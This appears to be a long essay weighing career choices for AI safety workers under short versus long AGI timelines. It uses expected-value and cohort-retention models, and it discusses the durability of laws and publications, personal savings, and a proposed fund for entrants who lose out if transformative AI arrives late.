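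Toby Ord draws three cases from his own experience. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. Many people who now work on the largest risks tell him the book inspired them.

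These cases show how much a slow project can achieve, but not how often one succeeds. Ord's estimate that Giving What We Can has had thousands of times the impact of his own giving is also probably too high, because some of its members would have donated without it.

His calculation about books is more useful, because anyone can put in their own numbers:

expected value = value if it arrives in time × (1 − chance that transformative AI comes first)

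Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an impact, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. Writing the book is still the better choice if a book that arrives in time would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. Someone persuaded by the forecasts of November 2026 might put the chance at one in two, and the book would then have to do more than twice as much good as the quick project.

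Quick work also has the advantage that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so a person's direct work does more good today. If this doubled the value of the quick project, the book would have to do 2.5 times as much good even at Ord's odds. Overall, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time.

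Training students can have the largest effect, because they can later train others. Suppose a researcher trains one new colleague every five years, and everyone they train does the same. If nobody left the field, one researcher in 2025 would lead to a group of 16 by 2045. If 5% left each year, the group would be nearly six, and if 10% left, only about two. An organisation that trains many people but loses them quickly gets little of this growth.

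A career in government becomes more valuable over time because rank brings authority. Junior officials work on questions that the head of their agency chooses. Forethought's research note on timelines similarly argues that helping a candidate win a state office or a junior national one is worth more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the politician has time to move up. But people gain this authority only if they stay, and someone who leaves an agency at 32 for an urgent campaign may have to start again near the bottom.

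*Policy career planning*, an essay from August 2026, opposes this approach. It predicts that the next one to four years will be critical and argues that, if so, a six-year PhD makes no sense. It also warns that a body of work may go out of date faster than it accumulates. It compares the coming years to March 2020, when the people who mattered most in the pandemic were not always the best-qualified epidemiologists. Some were well placed and reacted quickly, but others had spent years writing pandemic plans that suddenly became important, so the example also supports slow preparation.

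According to the same essay, motivated people can become leading experts on a narrow policy topic within about 12 months. This is encouraging for anyone who starts late, but it also means that newcomers can catch up with today's experts just as fast, so knowing one such topic gives little advantage twenty years later. The ability to master a new topic every few years would stay useful much longer.

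### Laws, theory and contacts

The evidence that laws last is unusually good. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed in more than 800 American state referendums since 1900. Luck largely decides votes this close, so later differences between the two groups should mostly reflect the votes themselves. A century later, just under 80% of the measures that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed. The best explanation was that people stop paying attention to a question once a vote has settled it. Smaller samples of national legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

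AI laws may be less durable. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they attracted more interest after the vote, and public interest in AI is likely to rise. Policies also seemed to persist less where politicians could easily adjust the terms. In the US Congress, for instance, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. AI laws contain many adjustable terms, such as the amount of computing power above which a rule applies.

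A law can also stay in force after technology has made it irrelevant. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that better algorithms could make meaningless. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, which gives the rule a better chance of still working in 2045. Badly drafted laws can last too, so someone who helps to write a law in a hurry may do harm for decades.

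Foundational research can stay useful for decades. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and others worked out how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. More than thirty years later, AI safety researchers drew on this idea in proposing that two AI systems debate before a human judge who knows less than either. Goldwasser now advises the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched. It offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), so theorists no longer depend entirely on the field's usual donors. However, most theory from the 1980s never found such a use, and nobody could have predicted which part would.

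A network of contacts lasts longest when its members don't all depend on the same funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes close links between the field's organisations. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from organisations with ties to effective altruism, including the largest funder of AI safety. For someone who knows only people in this circle, one funding crisis could make most of their contacts useless at once. Someone with far fewer contacts is better protected if they include people outside the field, such as a hospital regulator, a bank's head of risk and two academics.

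### Will forum posts count in 2045?

Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Others post preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Transformer attributes this partly to delay, since even the fastest conferences take about three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, compares three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

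David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Writing only for colleagues makes sense in a three-year plan, but by the mid-2040s most of those colleagues will probably have left the field, and strangers will have to judge the work.

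Outsiders already overlook some of this work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed 383 papers, focusing on peer-reviewed research with some influential preprints. It left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although it acknowledged both as central places for discussing AI safety. Even an excellent forum post does little for an applicant if the selection panel doesn't know the forum. Researchers who study language, meanwhile, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established academic venues and so rediscover existing methods.

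Climate science is a guide to which publications a mature field accepts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, gives priority to peer-reviewed work. According to Hicks and Ward's *IPCC report writing process*, it also lets authors cite "grey literature", such as government and industry reports, under certain conditions. If assessments of AI follow similar rules in 2045, a careful technical report from an established institute could be cited, but a forum post probably would not be.

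Governments, however, evidently don't insist that their experts work at universities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. Its writing group included people from Forethought, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI alongside university academics. But a well-known computer scientist chaired the report, and reviewers from many countries checked it, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how an official would treat an unreviewed post by one of the same people.

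Preprints should hold up fairly well because mainstream machine learning researchers use them too and later papers can cite them. Forum posts will probably count only if someone has turned their ideas into something more formal.

A planned journal could make this easier. *An alignment journal* describes a peer-reviewed publication that would give each article a permanent identifier and pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000. A reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, which would help readers from outside the field. The organisers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviews, which is 1.5 to 6% of what they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. They admit that academics might find the payments odd. A new journal also has no prestige at first, so a young researcher would be wise to send some papers to established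 venues too.

Someone could do excellent work inside an AI company for ten years and have very little published research to show people outside it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

### What goes out of date

Forethought thinks that detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques are most valuable if transformative AI comes soon. They would be worth much less in 2045. For example, a plan that names the officials who would carry it out can go out of date at the next election. Planners can preserve part of their work by separating the general argument from the instructions for particular people, although most won't have time to do so during an emergency.

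Access can disappear even faster. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. People whose influence came from helping carry out the order lost that influence within fifteen months. The government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so knowing how to work inside an institution can stay useful longer than knowing the people in charge.

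Ord recommends spending less time on daily news about AI. An hour every working day for five years adds up to about 1,250 hours, enough for eight demanding university courses at 150 hours each. People who work on policy can't simply stop. *Policy career planning* claims that officials were considering ideas in August 2026 that they would have laughed at four months earlier. Some jobs therefore require keeping up with the news, and it makes sense to spend as little time on it as the job allows.

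Ord also concludes that people who expect a long wait have less reason to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and the government. Someone who publishes a defence of a company's bad decision in 2026 to keep a seat at its meetings may find that defence still on record in 2040, after the company has gone.

### Savings, health and friends elsewhere

Savings, health and relationships outside the field are preparation just as courses and contacts are, because even people who know exactly what to study next may be unable to retrain without them. This kind of preparation matters much less if transformative AI arrives by 2030, because few people would have time for a second career.

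A person who spends $4,000 a month needs $48,000 to live for a year without pay. Saving $800 a month for five years would provide that, even with no investment return. The money could cover a year of study or a long search for a permanent job, or supplement lower pay for several years in a job with better prospects. Most people on short grants would struggle to save that much, which is another reason to move to a steady salary early.

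High earners can save much more. The average stipend for a PhD in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. An employee on that median salary who lived as cheaply as a PhD student could save four years' living costs for each year of work before tax, or perhaps two after tax. Few people live like that once they have a good salary, and those who get used to spending it would feel unable to do a PhD later.

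In an AI winter, someone who works for an AI company and keeps their savings in its shares could lose their job and savings in the same month, just when they needed to retrain. A broad index fund is safer for money set aside in case transformative AI arrives late.

Friendships can be just as concentrated. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. These ties help people work together and may be a great comfort while the field is doing well. If funding collapsed, though, a researcher's friends would be looking for the same few jobs, and might be unable to offer a spare room or an introduction to employers in other fields. A partner who worked outside AI, such as in a school or a hospital, would still have an income.

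Other preparation depends on health. A year's savings are of little use to someone too burned out to study, and experience in the field shows that burnout can outlast the job that caused it. People can't store up health as they store money, but they can keep sleeping properly during an emergency, especially when they don't know how long it will last.

### Changing course at 30 or 35

Members of the cohort may learn fairly soon whether they need a longer plan. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* argues that AI development will probably hit bottlenecks between about 2028 and 2032, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows significantly. Someone born in 2001 would be 31 at the end of that period. Most of the steps below also take few enough resources to begin earlier, while it is still unclear which will happen.

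80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* covers scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. Todd expects skills to gain value if AI cannot fully automate them or if they make AI more useful, such as social skills, management and judgement in messy situations. He gives the example of radiologists. AI reads medical images well, but radiologists' pay and employment have held up because reading images takes up only about a third of their time. The same could happen to people who test AI systems, if running the tests is only part of their job.

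In 2035, a 30-year-old evaluation engineer who left university after two years has spent ten years building tests for AI models. Transformative AI has not arrived, and AI agents now run most of the tests. The engineer knows how a test can mislead and has led a small team. But their reports appeared under an organisation's name, their statistics are weak, and some employers will not consider anyone without a degree.

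First, their daily work could change. They could leave the agents to run tests, and take responsibility for deciding what to measure, checking the agents' results and seeing projects through to the end. People who can do this are scarce. Todd says that METR has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that pace, completing them all would take between four and eight years.

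The engineer could also fill the gaps by writing about what they already know. A paper on why three tests failed would need little new research, and an academic co-author could help with the statistics and the conventions of formal publication. One peer-reviewed paper every two years would give them five by age 40. Finishing the degree part-time would take about five years at 12 hours a week, so it makes sense to start now and choose statistics courses wherever the rules allow.

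An engineer's best employer depends on why transformative AI is late. It might be a hospital group or a bank if AI has spread slowly, or a government inspectorate after a deliberate slowdown. If progress has stalled and donors have left, the engineer could fall back on ordinary software testing or security, with a year's savings to cover the move. In each case the engineer should take on a junior colleague or two, because no course teaches what the engineer has learned from ten years of misleading tests.

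A hypothetical policy fellow is 35 in 2033 and has lived on one-year grants since 2026. They have a master's degree, write well and know how a bill gets through a committee. Most of their briefs concern bills that have since passed or failed, and nearly all their contacts belong to one party. If looking for the next grant takes six weeks a year, they will lose more than a year of work every decade.

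The most valuable step for safety workers trained for short timelines is probably to join an institution that should still exist in 2045, such as a regulator, a standards body or a legislature's research service. They may have to accept a junior rank. A post that pays $15,000 less for three years would cost them $45,000, and savings equal to a year's living costs would just cover that. Workers without those savings might first need one more grant and a strict budget.

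Inside the institution, the fellow could choose to draft rules, design inspections and negotiate standards, which is slow work that campaigners tend to avoid. If legislators seldom revisit settled questions, a definition the fellow drafts in 2034 could still apply in 2054. The fellow would also benefit from learning a second subject, such as medical regulation or government purchasing, which would keep them employed if interest in AI faded and give officials in other departments a reason to know them.

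The old briefs may still be worth something. The fellow could rewrite the best two or three as articles for law or policy journals, leaving out the names of companies and officials and explaining what would still hold under a different government. To stay useful if AI progress suddenly speeds up, the fellow could also set aside a few weeks each year to learn a new topic the way *Policy career planning* recommends.

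At 45 the fellow would have about ten years' service and could compete for senior posts. By then they would probably have worked for ministers of more than one party, and colleagues in each party could vouch for them.

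## Was preparing for an early date worth the loss if the date was wrong?

The engineer and the policy fellow would each spend years repairing a career they had planned around 2030. They might regret their first choices, but regret does not show that the choices were bad when they made them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that people can feel like a "chump" without having made the wrong decision. He was talking about people whose slow projects become pointless because AI arrives early, but the point also applies to people who hurried and then had to wait.

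Given what its members could know at the time, the short-timeline cohort's choice looks sound for most people who could do useful work almost at once, and doubtful for many students who first needed years of training. By 2045, the cohort would probably contribute less than the patiently trained cohort. The size of the gap depends mainly on how many people leave, which nobody has measured over twenty years.

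### The case for insuring against an early date

If transformative AI arrives in 2029, it will be too late to do the work that should have come first, whereas people who prepared for 2029 will have sixteen years to change course if it arrives in 2045. Preparing for the early date is therefore a kind of insurance, and it can be worthwhile even if that date is unlikely.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) made this argument formally, years before the cohort entered the field. It gives three reasons to prefer work on risks that might come early: nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. The forum post introducing the study, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies the argument to AI and suggests that people may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon,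 even though Cotton-Barratt thought those scenarios relatively unlikely.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each doubling of the total work done before the deadline reduces the risk by the same amount, so that an extra person-year is worth less the more work others have done. If the field's staff, about 1,100 in 2025, grows by 10% a year, it will have done about 6,700 person-years of work by 2030 and 63,000 by 2045. An extra person-year is then worth about nine times as much if the deadline is 2030 as it is if the deadline is 2045. Someone choosing between work that helps only if the deadline is 2030 and work that helps only if it is 2045 should choose the first if they give the early date more than about a one in ten chance.

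People who entered the field from 2022 on had reason to think an early date was likely enough to justify preparing for it. Ord's essay mentions that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. Most of these entrants would not have needed to believe the most extreme forecasters to reach that conclusion.

Preparing for an early date also wastes less effort if the work remains useful when AI arrives later. One researcher who replied to Ord's essay thought this was usually true of work aimed at short timelines, and that work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. The researcher put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and concluded that most people should focus on short timelines.

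However, the calculation assumes that a year of hurried work is as useful as a year of work by someone with proper training. That is true for experienced researchers, who are already trained, but a second-year student might add very little by 2030, no matter how valuable an extra year of skilled work would be.

### Work that people cannot speed up later

The main objection concerns serial work, whose steps must be done one after another. Ord's example in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or only after ten. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan at once. But if it prepares only the plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted the time it could have spent building the earthworks, and hiring more builders in the tenth year may not make up for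 the delay.

According to the insurance argument, people can change course if time remains. But some work has to be done in sequence, which limits how much they can recover. A person who begins a doctorate in 2031 instead of 2025 finishes six years later than they otherwise would have, and so do the students they go on to train.

In 2014, Ord examined which kinds of work on existential risk are best done early. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help, which is a reason to leave direct work until later. Several other kinds of work benefit from an early start: setting a field's direction before it becomes large and hard to redirect, learning skills, recruiting people, and work that has to pass through many stages. He recommended more effort on direction, skills and growth over the following decade. Much of the cohort arrived towards the end of that decade, so even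 someone who accepted his advice could have thought it was time for direct work.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people should work on what would help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away, as well as on what would help if it comes within ten. Few dispute this for the field as a whole, but people disagree about how many should do each kind of work, and who they should be.

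According to Wiblin's summary, a five-year project might lose up to half of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but Ord rejects blanket advice to do only work that produces results within a year or two. He agrees that such work has special advantages. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and people with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution should take it.

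### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's research note goes further than either argument by estimating how much good people can do in each case. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines a strategy's leverage as the good it does in one of these scenarios, leaving aside how likely the scenario is.

People can improve the long-term future by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens. The note measures the two like this:

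impact on takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

impact on quality = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation comes in two to ten years. Direct work does the most good if automation comes early in that range, because few others will have had time to help. Money does the most good if automation comes late in the range, because new projects need time before they can spend it well. Work to improve the future, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, probably has the most leverage if automation is ten or more years away.

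The range of two to ten years begins early because people can reduce more risk when less time remains. It extends to 2035 because the note's two estimators think a future without takeover would be better if automation came then. On a scale where 1 means such a future is sure to go nearly as well as it could, the first estimator put its value at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The second gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Focusing on 2027 over 2035 therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce takeover risk more if automation came in 2027, by at least 29% on the first estimator's values or 54% on the second's. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do this, but is less convinced that funders could.

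The estimates are very tentative. Forethought says it has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The estimators describe several inputs as guesses they cannot explain, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily make short timelines look best. The note also contains a small arithmetic error, as the first estimator's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it doesn't change the order of the three dates, but it reduces that estimator's advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

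The distinction between people who can contribute immediately and people who can't matters most for the cohort. An engineer who moved from a technology company to model testing in 2023 fits Forethought's case for short timelines well, but a first-year student fits it badly because they would spend much of the time until 2027 learning. Forethought thinks outreach to school and university students is much less valuable if automation comes by 2027.

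### A student's calculation

One first-year student tried to work out the choice in a forum post. The options were to sprint, by moving into technical research as fast as possible, or to invest, by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field grow. The student guessed that sprinting would yield 5 units of impact on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, while investing would yield 0 and 50. If the two timelines are equally likely, the expected values are:

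sprint = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

invest = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

At 80% confidence in short timelines, investing still beats sprinting by 10 to 4.4. Sprinting is better only above about 91% confidence. The student thought that anyone that sure about something so uncertain should be worried.

The student admitted that the payoffs were invented and told readers to use their own. The general rule is that sprinting wins when the chance of short timelines is greater than

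G ÷ (G + L)

Here G is how much better investing does if AI comes later, and L is how much better sprinting does if it comes soon. In the student's example G is 48 and L is 5, which gives 48 ÷ 53, or 91%. Other payoffs give very different answers.

| Assumption | Sprint: soon, later | Invest: soon, later | Sprint wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's numbers | 5, 2 | 0, 50 | 91% |
| Sprinting does more good early | 20, 2 | 0, 50 | 71% |
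| Investing pays less | 5, 2 | 0, 10 | 62% |
| Both | 20, 2 | 0, 10 | 29% |
| The sprinter retrains later | 5, 30 | 0, 50 | 80% |
| The sprinter retrains, and does more good early | 20, 30 | 0, 50 | 50% |

The original example treats the sprint as permanent, so a sprinter who turns out to have more time still gets only 2 units. Retraining could recover much of the difference. If the benefits of investing grow by 10% a year, starting five years late leaves about 62% of them, or roughly the 30 units in the table. That assumes the sprinter does retrain, which burnout, rent or an expired visa could prevent.

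The 20 units are realistic for someone who already has useful skills, but the 5 may be too high for a beginner who can't find a job. With retraining, the experienced person needs only a 50% chance of an early date to justify an urgent career, while the beginner needs 80%. The same forecast can therefore justify an urgent career for one person and a degree for another.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers a similar method. A person writes down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were sure of each date, and how much good each plan would do. They then multiply each date's likelihood by its plan's impact and follow the plan with the highest result. The post responded to newcomers who dropped everything for urgent research without the experience to add much to it.

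One reader objected that people overestimate how long they need to train, since several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Another pointed out that if everyone used the method and did a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime. A third noted that a good plan should also test the forecast and the person's own ability, since someone who revisits their plan without new evidence learns nothing. An internship does this well, and a student who takes one before deciding whether to leave gains useful information in a single summer.

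The method also scores each plan only for the date it assumes, so it can miss the plan that is best overall. A degree in statistics, for example, might be second best for each of the three dates and still be the best choice across all of them. The post allows for this by suggesting that people who dislike risk blend their plans.

### Could the community change course?

The insurance argument depends heavily on Forethought's claim that a research community built for short timelines could move to other problems. To do so, its members would need to still be in the field, have skills that carry over, and find someone to pay them.

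Some evidence suggests that workers and training programs could adapt to a later date. Flash programmers moved to other technical work without losing pay, and MATS has already lengthened its program.

But many people may have left the field before anyone agrees that the date was wrong. The field's shortage of organisers would also make it harder to change direction, because that requires people who can start and close organisations.

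The claim is most convincing if AI spreads slowly or governments limit it, because either would create jobs for people who change course. If technical progress stalled instead, the community would have to change course when it had the least money and the fewest people.

Forethought's claim is about the community, which can also survive a move without many of its current members. New entrants in 2035 could keep the field alive even if most of the people who entered in 2024 had left.

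### What remains in 2045

A simple model can put the losses together:

value in 2045 = people remaining × share of skill still usable × share of access and trust kept + what the cohort leaves behind

Suppose that 1,000 people enter and twenty years pass. In the short-timeline cohort, 10% leave each year, the rest can still use 60% of their skill, and they keep 80% of their access and trust. In the patiently trained cohort, 5% leave each year and the shares are 80% and 95%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Leaving aside what they leave behind, the two cohorts are worth:

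short-timeline: 1,000 × 0.9^20 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 58

patiently trained: 1,000 × 0.95^20 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 272

The unit is a full equivalent, meaning one person who has kept all their skill and trust. On these figures, the patiently trained cohort is worth nearly five times as much as the cohort trained for short timelines. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs cause the difference.

| Short-timeline cohort | Full equivalents | Increase |
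|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 58 | |
| Trust kept rises from 80% to 95% | 69 | 19% |
| Usable skill rises from 60% to 80% | 78 | 33% |
| Yearly exits fall from 10% to 5% | 172 | 195% |
| All three | 272 | 367% |

Departures matter most because they compound. Even if everyone who remained kept all their skill and trust, a cohort that lost 10% of its members a year would be worth 122, less than half as much as the other cohort.

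The assumption that patient training halves the exit rate matters most to this comparison, and it is also one of the least certain. It may be wrong, since many scientists who trained slowly have also left research within a few years. If both cohorts lost 10% of their members a year, the patiently trained one would be worth 92 and the short-timeline one 58, a much smaller gap. The short-timeline cohort would be worth more only if it still lost 10% a year while the patiently trained one lost more than about 12%.

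Assuming a constant exit rate probably also overstates the cohort's losses. If 150 to 350 of every 1,000 entrants remained, as the retention evidence suggests, the cohort would be worth 72 to 168. The patiently trained cohort would also benefit from falling exit rates, so this alone does not close the gap between the two.

The lasting value of each cohort's work is harder to count, and it favours the people who started early. With 10% leaving each year, the short-timeline cohort would do about 8,800 person-years of work over the twenty years. If the patiently trained cohort spent its first six years studying, it would do about 7,500, even with only 5% leaving each year. To make up the whole difference in 2045, the short-timeline cohort's past work would still have to be worth 214 full equivalents more than the other cohort's. A well-drafted law might be worth that much, but most testing code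 from 2026 would be worth nothing by then.

### Comparing the price with the protection

The model also allows a rough comparison between the benefit of preparing for an early date and the loss if that date was wrong. In its first five years, the short-timeline cohort would do about 4,100 person-years of work, while most of the patiently trained cohort were still students. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, that work would be the benefit of having hurried. If it arrived in the mid-2040s and the decisive work took five years, the cohort would be short by 214 full equivalents throughout, or about 1,070 person-years.

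This comparison assumes for simplicity that these are the only two outcomes. If a hurried year is as useful as a full equivalent's year, hurrying is better when the early date has more than about a 21% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 34% if a hurried year is half as useful, and to 51% if it is a quarter as useful. Diminishing returns would lower all three thresholds, because extra work is worth more in a small field. Arrival in the 2030s would fall between the two outcomes.

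Someone who believed in 2023 that an early date was about as likely as a late one could therefore reasonably hurry if they already had useful skills. For a beginner, the expected gain from hurrying was at best about equal to the expected loss. The calculation also assumes that people could choose only between an urgent career and a slow one. A student who finished a degree while working part-time on AI safety, or took leave and kept their place, could have had much of the protection while giving up less.

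### Counting the people they train

The model has so far left out the people the cohort trains, who could easily outnumber the cohort itself. Suppose again that everyone trains one person every five years, and that trainees leave at the same rate as their trainers. Most trainees would have been trained recently, so each counts as a full equivalent.

| Short-timeline cohort | Patiently trained cohort | Short-timeline total | Patient total |
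|---|---|---|---|
| Trains nobody | Trains nobody | 58 | 272 |
| One person every 5 years | One every 5 years | 1,882 | 5,650 |
| One person every 5 years | One every 5 years, starting 5 years later | 1,882 | 2,782 |
| One person every 4 years | One every 5 years, starting 5 years later | 3,827 | 2,782 |

The patiently trained cohort still comes out ahead if both cohorts train people equally often, even when it starts five years later. The short-timeline cohort comes out ahead if it starts first and also trains people slightly more often, which is possible because a short fellowship takes less of a mentor's time than a doctorate. None of these totals requires implausible growth, since the largest implies about 9% a year, just below the 10 to 25% that Forethought reports for the effective altruism movement in the past.

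The table probably overstates the value of training because it counts everyone trained as an addition to the field. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, and some of the people one mentor teaches would have found another. There are also several fellowship places for each new post. If the field lacks posts, training someone every four years instead of every five mostly means more people competing for the same jobs. The short-timeline cohort could overtake the other cohort through training only if some of its members also created organisations that could employ the people they trained.

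Mentors also need to know enough to teach. An engineer who spent ten years on misleading tests has plenty to pass on, but someone who spent those years moving between four-month grants may know a little about many methods and never have seen a long project fail and recover. For these reasons, the patiently trained cohort would probably still be ahead in 2045, but by much less than 272 to 58.

### Who pays for the insurance

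In ordinary insurance, many people pay a little and the few who suffer a loss receive money. Preparing for an early date relied on people who gave up degrees, savings and stable jobs, and it protected everyone, including people who had never heard of AI safety. If transformative AI arrives late, the public and the funders will have had years of protection they turned out not to need, and many of the people who provided it will be looking for work at 35 without a degree.

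A funder who supports 50 people preparing for 2030 and 50 preparing for 2045 has spent half the money well whichever date is right, but none of those people can split a career that way. According to Wiblin, Ord's preferred solution is for the field to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, so that each person doesn't have to prepare for all of them. This is probably the most efficient arrangement, but the people who prepared for the wrong date bear the whole loss.

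That loss would fall hardest on people with few savings and on foreign students. People from wealthy families can absorb the loss if the date is wrong, so a field that leaves individuals to bear the risk will tend to recruit from such families.

No one seems to have worked out what the field owes the workers who lose out if the date was wrong. One view is that it owes them nothing, because they were adults who could read the same forecasts as everyone else, and many enjoyed the work and earned a living from it. Setting money aside for them would also leave less for reducing risk before 2030, which is what they joined to do.

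This argument is persuasive for a 30-year-old engineer who changed jobs. It is weaker for a 20-year-old who left university after a program director told them that only three years remained. The director knew more about the field, gained from the student's work and would keep their own qualifications whatever happened. An organisation that encourages people to take a risk for everyone's benefit has some duty to help them if it goes badly, and the duty is greater the younger they are and the less it paid them.

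The United States accepted a duty of this kind towards people whose education the Second World War had interrupted. The GI Bill of 1944 paid veterans' tuition and gave them a living allowance while they studied. Many had been conscripted, so their claim was stronger than a volunteer's. But eligibility did not depend on whether a veteran's service had turned out to matter.

A similar fund for AI safety would be fairly cheap. Suppose two years of university cost $100,000 in tuition and living expenses, and 100 of every 1,000 entrants needed help to finish a degree. The fund would then pay $10 million per 1,000 entrants, or $10,000 each, equal to two months of the MATS stipend. If transformative AI has a one in three chance of arriving late, the expected cost is about $3,300 per entrant.

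But an insurer could not charge so little. House fires happen at different times, so premiums from one street can pay for a fire in another. A late date would affect everyone at once, so the fund would need the full $10,000 per person before the claims arrived. Like individual savers, it would also have to avoid AI companies' shares.

A funder's promise to pay for students to finish their degrees later might persuade more of them to leave, but it would also give the funder a reason to discourage them. At present, an organisation that hires a second-year student gains two years of work and bears none of the cost of the missing degree. If it had to pay for that degree later, it might ask the student to take a leave of absence, or offer part-time work until graduation.
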